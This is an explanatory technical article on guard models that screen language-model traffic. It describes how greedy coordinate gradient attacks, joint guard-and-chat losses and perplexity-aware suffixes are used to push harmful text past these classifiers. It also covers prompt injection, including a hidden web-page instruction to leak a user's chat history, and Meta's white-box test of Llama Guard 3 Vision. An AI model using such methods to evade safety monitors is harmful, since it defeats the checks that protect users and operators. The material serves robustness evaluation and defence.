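# Robustness of guard models to greedy coordinate gradient attacks and prompt injection

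## Guard models, their attackers and how evasion is measured

A guard model is a classifier that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model. It labels each piece of text, such as a user's question, a web page or a drafted answer, as safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software blocks the unsafe text. Developers already train language models to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, and a guard adds another check without changing the model's weights. Operators use guards with chatbots and with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as an email account or a browser.

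A guard is a neural network trained on examples, so an attacker can search for inputs it gets wrong. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a classifier mislabel it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) extend this to guards, where one input can fool both the protected model and the detector in front of it. Published success rates for these attacks range from almost zero to almost 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who plays the attacker and what counts as a success.

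### How a guard turns text into a verdict

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a language model used as a classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers had labelled. Each input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction about whose messages to assess, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the numbers of the violated categories.

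A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability that the guard's first token is "unsafe" therefore serves as a score between 0 and 1. Changing the wording of the instruction switches the model from prompt classification (is the user's message unsafe?) to response classification (is the answer unsafe?). The policy is text in the input, so an operator can rewrite it. Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated categories from the policy in a training example and changed the example's label to "safe", so that the guard would learn to follow the categories listed in its input.

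Meta's Prompt Guard models instead use an encoder, a network that converts a whole text into vectors and generates no text, with a small classification head that converts the vectors into a score for each class. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The larger version is about an eightieth the size of the first Llama Guard, and the smaller one takes about 19 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor. Prompt Guard 2 takes no policy as input and is designed to detect only explicit techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Its predecessor was designed to catch any text that might redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because a classifier without access to the user's request cannot tell a hijacking from a legitimate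 instruction.

Either construction ends in a number. Write s(x) for the score of a text x and t for a threshold that the operator chooses. The guard's output is then

g(x) = 1 (unsafe) if s(x) ≥ t, and g(x) = 0 (safe) otherwise.

Evading the guard means finding a harmful x whose score falls below t.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard uses both constructions. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes a generative version that writes its label and a streaming version with classification heads that judges a text token by token as it arrives. Both versions have a middle label, "controversial", which testers have to count as either safe or unsafe. Operators can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful, without specially training it.

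*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both purpose-built guards and general models used as guards. The table below lists purpose-built guards with downloadable weights that appear repeatedly in the 2025 and 2026 tests. Most of the sizes and base models come from *TRACE* (2026) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025).

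| Guard | Developer | Built on | Parameters | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 | 12 billion | writes a label |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | writes a label, or classification heads |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM | Granite | 8 billion | writes a label |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | writes a label |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | 2 or 9 billion | writes a label |
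| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral | 7 billion | writes a label |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 20 billion | writes a label with an explanation |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | DeBERTa | 22 or 86 million | encoder with classification head |

PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI are also encoders, and both specialise in prompt injection. Lakera Guard and Google's Model Armor are commercial services. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect Anthropic's own models and are not available as a separate product, so Waibl and colleagues left them out. The list is changing slowly. *PGuard* (2026), which proposes a guard built from the protected model's internal signals, still includes Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard among its baselines.

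### Where the guard sits

Call the protected model M and a fixed refusal R ("Sorry, I cannot assist with that"). A guard placed before the model turns the whole system into a function F:

F(x) = M(x) if g(x) = 0, and F(x) = R otherwise.

When a guard runs after the model, it reads the model's answer, usually together with the question. The condition becomes g(x, M(x)) = 0 and the rest stays the same. The change matters because the attacker writes x directly but can influence M(x) only through the model.

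Agents also need checks on the results their tools return. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of a travel-planning agent that opens a review site where someone has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside server. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page when it arrives. If the score is too high, the software drops the page from the agent's context and the agent continues without it, so the user loses one source rather than the whole answer, as would happen if the guard flagged the user's prompt. If the guard misses the instruction, a component called AlignmentCheck may still stop the attack. It uses a large language model to judge whether the agent's latest steps still serve what the user wanted, and it can halt the agent before the data leaves.

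*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful only if the guard returns "allow" and a judge finds that the model's output meets the harmful goal, both for the same input. An attack therefore fails if the guard blocks the input, even if it would have worked on the model, or if the guard allows the input but the output does not meet the goal.

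### Who attacks, and with what access

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get something the model's developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, a web page or a tool result, and the agent carries them out as though the user had given them. Nasr and colleagues add that jailbreaks mostly aim at content that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, while injections harm particular people by leaking their data, deleting their files or sending messages in their name.

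A guard that is good against one of these may be useless against the other. "Move the meeting and delete the old file" contains nothing that Llama Guard's categories forbid, and it is an attack only because of where the text came from. When Waibl and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether injected texts were harmful, the benchmark counted a correct "no" to a mild injection as a miss. For the same reason, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) says that a test of injection detection must embed the instruction in a host document, since giving the detector a bare instruction doesn't measure injection detection.

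Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the guard. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute how each part of the input affects the score. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the optimisation attack described in the next section, requires this access. An attacker with black-box access to scores can submit texts and see from the score whether a small edit helped. If the system returns only a label, the search is slow because most edits don't change the label. An attacker with no access has to write a single text without testing it on the guard first.

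Anyone can download the weights of the guards in the table, so an operator who deploys one unchanged in effect gives every attacker white-box access to an exact copy. Only the choice of threshold stays private. A hosted service exposes less. A third party who plants an injection in a web page often gets no feedback from the target, because someone else runs the agent that reads the page, but the attacker can still test the injection against a downloaded guard.

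### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a fixed text written without reference to the guard being tested. Most benchmarks consist of static attacks collected from the internet or earlier papers. A transferred attack is optimised against a different model and then tried on this guard. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how the defence works and repeatedly revises the attack based on the results.

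Security engineers assume an adaptive attacker who knows the design, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. Designs leak, and in this field their makers publish them. A test also fails to show that a defence is robust if the defence held only because the tester did not know about it or gave up early. Nasr and colleagues therefore give their attackers generous computing power, and do not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. They also criticise evaluations that look adaptive but only run a stock algorithm such as GCG on a small compute budget, without adjusting it to the defence, and then report that it failed.

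Waibl and colleagues deliberately left gradient-optimised attacks out of their static test, because such strings are tied to the model used to find them, and a guard's score on them partly reflects that model. A fixed set also tests all 33 systems on the same texts, which no adaptive attack does. These are fair reasons to use a static test for ranking guards on ordinary traffic, but not for measuring robustness, because a fixed set contains only a sample of the texts an attacker could send. The miss rate it gives is best read as a lower bound, and the rate under a determined attacker may be anywhere above it.

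Tests with adaptive attackers have a limit too, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. They are also rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of tools that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's record of actions, and found only one that tested adaptive attackers.

### What the rates measure

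The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the guard labels safe. It is also called the false negative rate, and Wang and colleagues call it the pass guardrail rate in their survey. The detection rate, or recall, is one minus the miss rate.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guard flags. It depends heavily on which harmless inputs the testers pick. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that did almost perfectly on held-out data similar to its training data but flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. The rate depends as much on how the testers label inputs. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless question worded like a jailbreak as harmless, so flagging it is an error. Chennabasappa and colleagues test for the jailbreak technique regardless of content, so by their standard the same flag may be correct.

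Lowering the threshold t catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A common summary of performance across all thresholds is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Models with similar AUROCs can still differ widely at low false positive rates, which matter in practice. On Meta's English test set, the two generations of Prompt Guard had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.98, but at a 1% false positive rate the older one caught 21.2% of attacks and the larger version of the newer one caught 97.5%.

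Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the whole system, guard included, does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes with the defence switched on. Both need to be compared with results from the same system without a guard, because some tasks fail and some attacks don't succeed even then. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, travel and banking tasks with injections planted in the tool results. In the recorded runs of ten language models that Chennabasappa and colleagues used, agents without a guard completed 47.7% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time.

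That last figure shows why nobody should set a miss rate beside an attack success rate. A system without a guard has a miss rate of 100%, and here its attack success rate was 17.6%, because the models ignored most of the injections unaided. For a guard that checks inputs, the two are linked by

attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed attacks that the model then carries out.

The attack success rate depends on both the guard and the model it protects, so a system with a better guard can have a higher rate. Suppose guard A misses 40% of attacks and its model complies with 20% of those, giving an attack success rate of 8%. Guard B misses only 20%, but its model complies with 60% of those, giving a rate of 12%. These compliance rates can't be taken from a test of the unguarded model, because rewording an attack to get it past the guard may make it less or more effective against the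 model.

The terminology makes this mistake easy to make. Shire and Kim define attack success as evading the detector and leave out the protected model, so what they call a success is called a miss here. In jailbreak tests, the judge that decides whether an answer was harmful is usually another language model, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool the judge too.

### Rare attacks and the threshold

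Suppose a company runs an injection detector over 100,000 incoming documents, of which 100 contain an attack. The detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless documents, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real is the precision. With π for the share of attacks in the traffic, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate,

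precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the samples are attacks. Test sets do have such high shares. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied the share. When they recalculated the precision of one of their own detectors for traffic with 2% attacks, it was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every true one, even though the detector's AUROC was 0.879.

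This arithmetic limits how far an operator can lower the threshold. If a lower threshold catches 99 of the 100 attacks but raises the false positive rate to 3%, the four extra catches come with 1,998 extra false alarms, and precision falls to about 3%. *PromptShield* (2025) suggests that providers are unlikely to deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because a single task may involve many documents. At a 1% false positive rate, 18% of harmless tasks with twenty documents would trigger at least one alarm, assuming independent errors. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) treats detection at a 1% false positive rate as the relevant measure for a detector that screens every tool result.

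Even a false positive rate of 1% is lenient, because the rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms in the example to be real. Few test sets are large enough to confirm a rate that low. Waibl and colleagues point out that zero false alarms on their 300 harmless prompts is still compatible with a true rate of 1.3%. By the same calculation, supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 4,000 harmless documents with no false alarms.

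The harm from low precision depends on what an alarm triggers. Silently dropping one web page from an agent's context does far less harm than calling an analyst or refusing a customer, so an operator who only drops pages can use a lower threshold. Attackers who evade the guard do not reduce the number of false alarms. If an adaptive attacker in the example cuts the detection rate from 95% to 20%, the operator still has to handle 999 false alarms, but gets only 20 true ones instead of 95.

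## How greedy coordinate gradient is turned on a classifier

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a search procedure that changes a short string one token at a time until a neural network gives the output an attacker wants. It needs white-box access to the network. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed it for chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They appended a 20-token adversarial suffix to a harmful request and searched for tokens that would make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help.

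They aimed at the opening because a model that has started to comply will usually carry on. Asking for one exact harmful text would have tied the suffix to a single request and ruled out other answers that served the attacker equally well. Aiming at the first word alone carried a different risk, since a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless could also make the model say "sure". With x for the input and y₁ … y_H for the tokens of the desired opening, GCG minimises the loss

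L_chat(x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

which falls as the opening becomes more likely.

GCG's central step, using gradients to choose text replacements, is older than chat models. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that researchers had been attacking text classifiers for years. One of those attacks, HotFlip, used this step in 2017, and AutoPrompt applied it to language-model prompts in 2020. Using GCG against a guard model applies the technique to a classifier again.

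### The objective for a guard

The attacker wants a guard that writes its verdict to choose "safe", so the loss becomes

L_guard(x) = −log p("safe" | x).

The network converts raw scores into probabilities. If nearly all the probability falls on the two labels, only the difference between their raw scores matters. This difference is the margin, m(x) = z_unsafe(x) − z_safe(x). The guard's probability of "unsafe" is then 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the margin. An encoder with a classification head works the same way, with the head's two outputs as the raw scores.

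The operator's threshold t sets how far the margin has to fall. The guard flags a text when m(x) ≥ log(t / (1 − t)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about −2.2 for 0.1. A lower threshold therefore makes the attacker search further, but also causes more false alarms.

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, used this objective to test Meta's guard for conversations that include images. The search changed only the added string and left the harmful request intact, so the correct label was still "unsafe".

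### One iteration, step by step

A network cannot take a derivative with respect to a word, so GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies this list by a table of embeddings, and the loss is therefore a smooth function of the numbers in the list, even though only lists with a single 1 correspond to real text. One backward pass through the guard gives a slope for every token at every position in the suffix. The predicted effect of replacing token a with token b at position i is

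ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂e(i, b) − ∂L/∂e(i, a).

For each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the lowest slopes. It draws a random batch of swaps from these shortlists, each changing one token. It then runs the guard on each resulting text (a forward pass) and keeps the text with the lowest measured loss. The next iteration computes a new gradient at that text. In Zou and colleagues' version of the algorithm, the best text in the batch always replaces the current one, so the loss sometimes rises from one iteration to the next.

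GCG uses the gradient only to suggest candidate swaps, because the gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change, while a swap replaces one token with another and the loss may curve sharply in between. Forward passes measure a swap's effect exactly, but there are too many possible swaps to measure them all. A 20-token suffix and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens give about 640,000 single swaps. One backward pass roughly ranks all of them, and GCG then uses forward passes to measure a batch of 512, fewer than one in a thousand.

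Zou and colleagues tested how often GCG and three earlier methods could make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output an exact string. Two of the earlier methods, which follow gradients through continuous stand-ins for tokens, never succeeded. AutoPrompt, which does test its candidates but considers only one position per step, succeeded on 25% of the strings. GCG tests the same number of candidates per step but considers all positions, and it succeeded on 88%.

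To illustrate both parts of an iteration, suppose the suffix has two positions and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The suffix starts as "A A", which gives the guard a margin of +2.0. The threshold is 0.5, so the attacker needs a margin below 0. Each position's shortlist holds one token.

| Round | Swap | Margin the gradient predicts | Margin the forward pass measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
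| 1 | Position 1, A to B | +0.2 | +1.1 | dropped |
| 1 | Position 2, A to C | +0.8 | +0.6 | kept |
| 2 | Position 1, A to C | −0.1 | −0.2 | kept |
| 2 | Position 2, C to B | +0.5 | +0.9 | dropped |

In the first round, B at position 1 ranks highest by gradient, but that swap lowers the margin only to +1.1. The swap at position 2 lowers it to +0.6, so the search keeps that one. The second round's shortlist includes C at position 1, which was absent from the first round's, because changing one token alters the effect of the others. This swap lowers the margin to −0.2 and flips the label. The guard's probability of "unsafe" has fallen from 0.88 to 0.45, so an operator with a threshold of 0.3 would still have caught this text.

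### What the search costs

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 forward passes for one 20-token suffix. Jain and colleagues count 513,000 model evaluations for the version that attacks two models at once. That is 513 evaluations per model at each step, presumably the 512 candidates plus the pass that computes the gradient. They estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where pixels vary continuously and an attacker can follow the gradient.

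*Claudini* (2026), a comparison of attack algorithms, equalises computing budgets using the approximation that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token. For a guard with 8 billion parameters and an input of 500 tokens, 256,000 passes would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about an hour and a half. An encoder the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2 would need roughly a hundredth as many operations. Nasr and colleagues say a secure defence should withstand at least a day of computing on a cluster, which is far more than either total.

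An attacker can also search for a single suffix to use on many requests by adding up the losses for several prompts and lowering the total. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. Each step takes more computation because the attacker has to test every candidate on every prompt, but the finished suffix can be reused without further optimisation.

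### Whether a guard is an easier target than a chat model

Attacking a guard is arguably easier than forcing a language model to begin its response with specific text, because the attacker has less output to control. To force a ten-token opening, an attacker has to make all ten tokens likely, and even if each has a probability of 90%, the whole opening has a probability of only 35%. A guard's verdict is one token or one score, so the attacker only has to move it across the threshold.

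A guard's loss directly measures the attacker's goal, which is to change the guard's verdict. In an attack on a chat model, GCG instead optimises for a chosen opening to the reply, as a proxy for a harmful answer. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a model may produce the desired opening and then refuse anyway, or write something harmless. According to *ECHO* (2026), most of GCG's successors still optimise signs of compliance and do not score the full reply. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), checking only how a reply began substantially overestimated success compared with having GPT-4o judge its meaning. With a guard, the forward pass that scores a candidate also shows whether the attack has succeeded, so the search can stop as soon as it does.

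Chi and colleagues got most of their harmful prompts past Llama Guard 3 Vision with at most 6,400 candidate evaluations per prompt, a fortieth of the original budget. Most of the successful searches needed no more than half that many. This fits the argument but doesn't settle it, because they did not run the same small search on a chat model.

The argument also does not apply to every guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, so the label depends on that reasoning as well as on the input. *Claudini* reports that existing optimisers got fewer than half of the test queries past this guard, while optimisers written by AI agents got 80% past it.

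More importantly, a successful attack must also draw a harmful answer from the model after passing the guard. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024), which uses a different search method, found that texts optimised against Llama Guard alone passed it 79% of the time. Only 3.5% both passed and drew a harmful answer, compared with 30% when the search optimised for both. So the claim is plausible for the miss rate, but we can infer little from it about the attack success rate.

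### One string for two models

An attacker who wants to get past the guard and also obtain a harmful answer can combine the two losses. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tests detectors with a weighted sum of this kind:

L(x) = (1 − λ) L_chat(x) + λ L_guard(x), with λ between 0 and 1.

The iteration stays the same, except that each candidate now needs a forward pass through both models. The search is harder because a swap can lower one model's loss while raising the other's. Suppose one swap lowers the guard's loss by 1.4 but raises the chat model's by 2.0, while a second swap lowers both by 0.3. If each loss has a weight of one half, the first swap raises the weighted sum by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.3. The search takes the second, so it makes much slower progress against the guard than it would if it attacked the guard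 alone.

A weighted sum also measures success imperfectly, because an attack succeeds only when the same text passes the guard and gets the model to comply. A string that easily passes the guard but that the model firmly refuses can have the same sum as one that almost achieves both. If λ is too small, the guard flags the result, and if it is too large, the model refuses.

When two models divide text into the same tokens, the attacker can add their gradients entry by entry, as Zou and colleagues did with several versions of Vicuna. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that an attacker otherwise has to restrict the search to tokens that both vocabularies contain. Llama Guard 3 shares its vocabulary with the Llama 3.1 models it was built to protect, but Prompt Guard 2, which is built on DeBERTa, does not. A mismatch complicates the search but doesn't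 rule it out, because both models can still score any finished text.

### Why a guard that reads the response is harder to optimise against

When the guard judges the model's answer, the attacker's string affects the verdict through the text the model generates. The model generates this text by repeatedly picking one token from a list of probabilities. A small change in the input usually leaves the pick unchanged and occasionally switches it to a different token. The gradient of the pick with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the token switches, so the backward pass from the guard's verdict stops before it reaches the attacker's string.

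*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes two ways around this. One replaces the discrete choice of a token with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. The other is reinforcement learning, which uses the guard's classification as the reward and needs no gradient through the text.

Measuring the candidates also takes much more compute. In an attack on a chat model alone, the attacker already knows the desired opening, and a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in it. The response guard needs a complete answer, which the chat model has to generate token by token. At the original settings, the attacker would have to generate 256,000 answers for one suffix.

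An attacker can still attack most response guards directly, because they read the user's question along with the answer. A suffix in the question can push the guard towards "safe" regardless of what the model writes. Chi and colleagues found this far less effective than attacking prompt classification, apparently because the guard relied mainly on the answer. Placing the suffix in the answer worked much better, but an attacker would have to make the protected model both comply and copy out a string prepared before the answer was known. A universal suffix would work after any answer, but the model would still have to reproduce it.

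### Perplexity, and filters based on it

Strings found by GCG usually look like gibberish, since nothing in the loss rewards readable text. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) traced the high perplexity of successful attacks to adjacent token pairs that are rare or absent in ordinary text. Some of the rare pairs occur mainly in Reddit posts or computer code.

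Jain and colleagues proposed a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' test set. At most 1% of the GCG attacks on five chat models got past the filter.

They also tried computing perplexity separately for short windows of text, because ordinary text around a suffix can hide its high perplexity. In a hypothetical example, an 80-token request with a perplexity of 20 is followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, and the perplexity of the whole is only about 69. If the same suffix is in a 2,000-token web page that also has a perplexity of 20, the total is about 21, but a ten-token window inside the suffix still has a perplexity of 10,000. Windows therefore matter most for the long documents in which attackers plant indirect injections.

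Ordinary users also write odd text, including code, lists and unusual names. The filter flagged an average of 6% of harmless instructions, and the windowed version 9%, well above the 1% false positive rate that the previous section treated as lenient. Jain and colleagues therefore suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) still uses such a filter as one of its baseline defences. It computes the probabilities with GPT-2, a small, older model, because commercial services do not reveal theirs. To avoid false positives, it also sets the threshold at the maximum over a set of harmful requests. Jain and colleagues' figures show that a threshold with no false alarms on those requests can still produce many on other traffic.

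Boreiko and colleagues replaced the neural network with counts of adjacent token pairs in a corpus of a trillion tokens. Their model takes little compute to run, and anyone can look up which pair caused a prompt to be flagged. An attacker who knows about either filter can add perplexity to the objective, and doing so reduces GCG's success less than the early results suggested. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), for example, optimises for the chat model, the guard and fluency together.

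### What later variants changed

GCG now has more than thirty variants. *Mask-GCG* (2025) surveys several that reduce the computation the search needs: one screens candidates with a small draft model, one uses gradients from earlier steps as momentum, and another changes several positions at once. Mask-GCG itself learns which suffix tokens contribute little and removes them. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) run several short searches instead of one long one and report higher success in less time.

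Other variants change the loss. TAO-Attack penalises refusals, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes GCG++ as replacing the log-probability with a margin-type loss. Improvements to the search apply directly to guards, but changes to the loss may not. A penalty on refusals doesn't help against a guard that only outputs a label, whereas a margin loss suits such a guard well because its decision depends on the margin between the label scores.

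*Claudini* compared 33 methods with equal computing budgets. Each method had to make five open models output random ten-token sequences. This task tests the optimiser and removes any advantage from tricks specific to jailbreaking. The table shows the average loss for some of the methods, and lower is better.

| Method | Main change from GCG | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | scores candidates differently (refusal penalty removed for this test) | 3.26 |
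| MAC | momentum | 3.85 |
| MC-GCG | several positions per step | 3.88 |
| Probe Sampling | draft model screens candidates | 4.10 |
| GCG | none | 4.43 |
| Mask-GCG | learned masks (token removal switched off for this test) | 5.62 |
| GCG++ | margin-type loss in the original | 6.83 |
| T-GCG | simulated annealing, which adds randomness to the search | 9.95 |

Plain GCG came eighth, ahead of many methods published as improvements on it. With 100 trials of automatic tuning, its loss fell to 3.26, about the same as that of the best untuned methods. The exact order may not hold for guards, because the differences near the top are small compared with the variation between target sequences, and random sequences are much harder targets than a one-token label. Inconsistent names also make results harder to compare across papers. The method listed here as MC-GCG is called I-GCG in *ECHO* and *Mask-GCG*,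 but *Claudini* uses that name for a different algorithm.

Results on chat models vary even more. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collected published success rates for GCG against Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, which ranged from 23.7% to 88%. Boreiko and colleagues measured 36% on the same model with a different set of requests, but only 10% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models, and that annealing helped little when GPT-4o judged the answers.

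A hand-written prompt template may matter more than gradients. In Boreiko and colleagues' test, a random search that started from such a template and used no gradients succeeded 89% of the time on average, against 28% for GCG. When *Claudini* removed the template, the same method finished near the bottom, so much of its success probably came from the template.

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. A failed GCG attack is therefore weak evidence that a guard is robust. A successful attack is much stronger evidence that the guard is vulnerable, because anyone can check the string that fooled it.

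## White-box tests of published guards

Few developers have published results from testing their own guard against attacks optimised with full access to its weights. Meta did so in November 2024 for Llama Guard 3 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter guard for conversations that include an image. Chi and colleagues, who built the guard and ran the test, aimed only to improve safety under typical use, because they consider complete robustness to manipulation impossible with current methods.

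### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful text-only conversations, each consisting of a user's prompt and an agent's response, to find a suffix that made "safe" as probable as possible. They ran a second attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), on another 100 harmful conversations whose prompts contained an image. PGD repeatedly shifts the pixel values in the direction that makes "safe" more likely. In each run, they capped how much any pixel value could change on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

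The last column of the table gives the share of initially caught conversations that the guard missed under attack. This share is calculated by assuming that the guard still missed the conversations it had missed without an attack.

| What the guard judged | What the attacker changed | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Suffix in the prompt | 4% | 72% | 71% |
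| Response | Suffix in the prompt | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| Response | Suffix in the response | 16% | 75% | 70% |
| Prompt | Image, each pixel by at most 8 | 21% | 70% | 62% |
| Prompt | Image, no limit | 21% | 82% | 77% |
| Response | Image, each pixel by at most 8 | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| Response | Image, no limit | 6% | 27% | 22% |

Each row covers 100 conversations, so sampling error is considerable. The 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 80% for the 72% figure and about 22% to 40% for the 30% figure.

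For image prompts, the result with the smallest pixel change is the easiest to interpret. A shift of 8 levels leaves the picture recognisable, so a harmful prompt remains harmful. With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture altogether, which may change the correct label. Chi and colleagues give the example of "how do I buy this" next to an image, where the harm depends on the object shown. If the attack turned that object into noise, "safe" might be the correct label. This is less of a problem in response classification, because the harmful response remains whatever happens to the image.

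### Why the position of the suffix matters

GCG overturned about 70% of the guard's correct verdicts when the suffix was in the message being judged, whether prompt or response. It overturned only 17% when the suffix was in the prompt and the guard judged the response. The image attack showed a similar gap. These figures suggest that response classification is no harder to fool than prompt classification if the attacker can write in the response. It is protected because attackers normally write only the prompt.

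The guard's training probably explains the gap. Meta's training data included both benign and violating responses, which teaches a guard to base its verdict on the response. The guard must still consider the prompt, because an answer like "yes, about two spoonfuls" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question. A suffix added to the prompt can therefore still affect the verdict, and the miss rate nearly doubled.

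The 75% case is hard to achieve in practice because the protected model would have to copy out the prepared string after a harmful response. Chi and colleagues also optimised each suffix for a particular response they already had. Operators normally hide flagged responses, so a real attacker can't simply collect them and optimise against them.

Chi and colleagues mention one exception, an attacker with access to the protected model. If an operator runs an open model, the attacker can download the same one and generate responses privately. Even then, asking the model to append a string changes the prompt, which may change the response, and random sampling can produce a different response each time.

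Chi and colleagues recommend using both prompt and response classification. An attacker who controls only the prompt would then need one suffix that passes both checks and also gets the model to comply. They did not test this combined attack. Multiplying 72% by 30% would not predict its success rate, because the two figures come from different suffixes and the conversations that are easy to get past one check may also be easy to get past the other. They also recommend adding a perplexity filter.

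### How the unattacked miss rate depends on the test set

The share of correct verdicts that an attack overturns is a better basis for comparison than the ratio of the miss rates before and after it, because the ratio depends on the starting rate. On those 100 text prompts, the attack overturned 71% of correct verdicts and raised the miss rate eighteenfold, from 4% to 72%. On Meta's internal test set of prompts with images, the guard's recall was 0.623, so it missed 37.7% of harmful prompts without any attack. If an attack there also overturned 71% of correct verdicts, the miss rate would rise to about 82%, little more than double the starting rate. The share overturned may also vary between test sets.

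Whether prompts or responses are easier for the guard to classify depends on the test set. Without an attack, the guard missed 4% of prompts and 16% of responses in the text-only sample, compared with 21% of prompts and 6% of responses in the image sample, and 37.7% of prompts and 8.4% of responses in the internal set. Chi and colleagues attribute the low recall on the internal prompts to the ambiguity of short questions about images.

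The GCG test also used text-only inputs, which the guard was not designed for. Meta included text-only examples, paired with dummy images, in the training data for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but it advises against using the model as a text-only classifier and recommends the 8-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 instead. Chi and colleagues did not attack those text guards, so the rate for them may be higher or lower than 72%.

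### What "upper bound" means here

Chi and colleagues consider their results "a reasonable upper-bound" for the guard's vulnerabilities in practice, because they gave their attacker advantages a real one would usually lack. This is fair for the response attacks, where the attacker knew the response in advance, but less convincing for prompt classification. Anyone can download the weights, and every user controls the prompt, so the 72% comes from an attacker with ordinary access.

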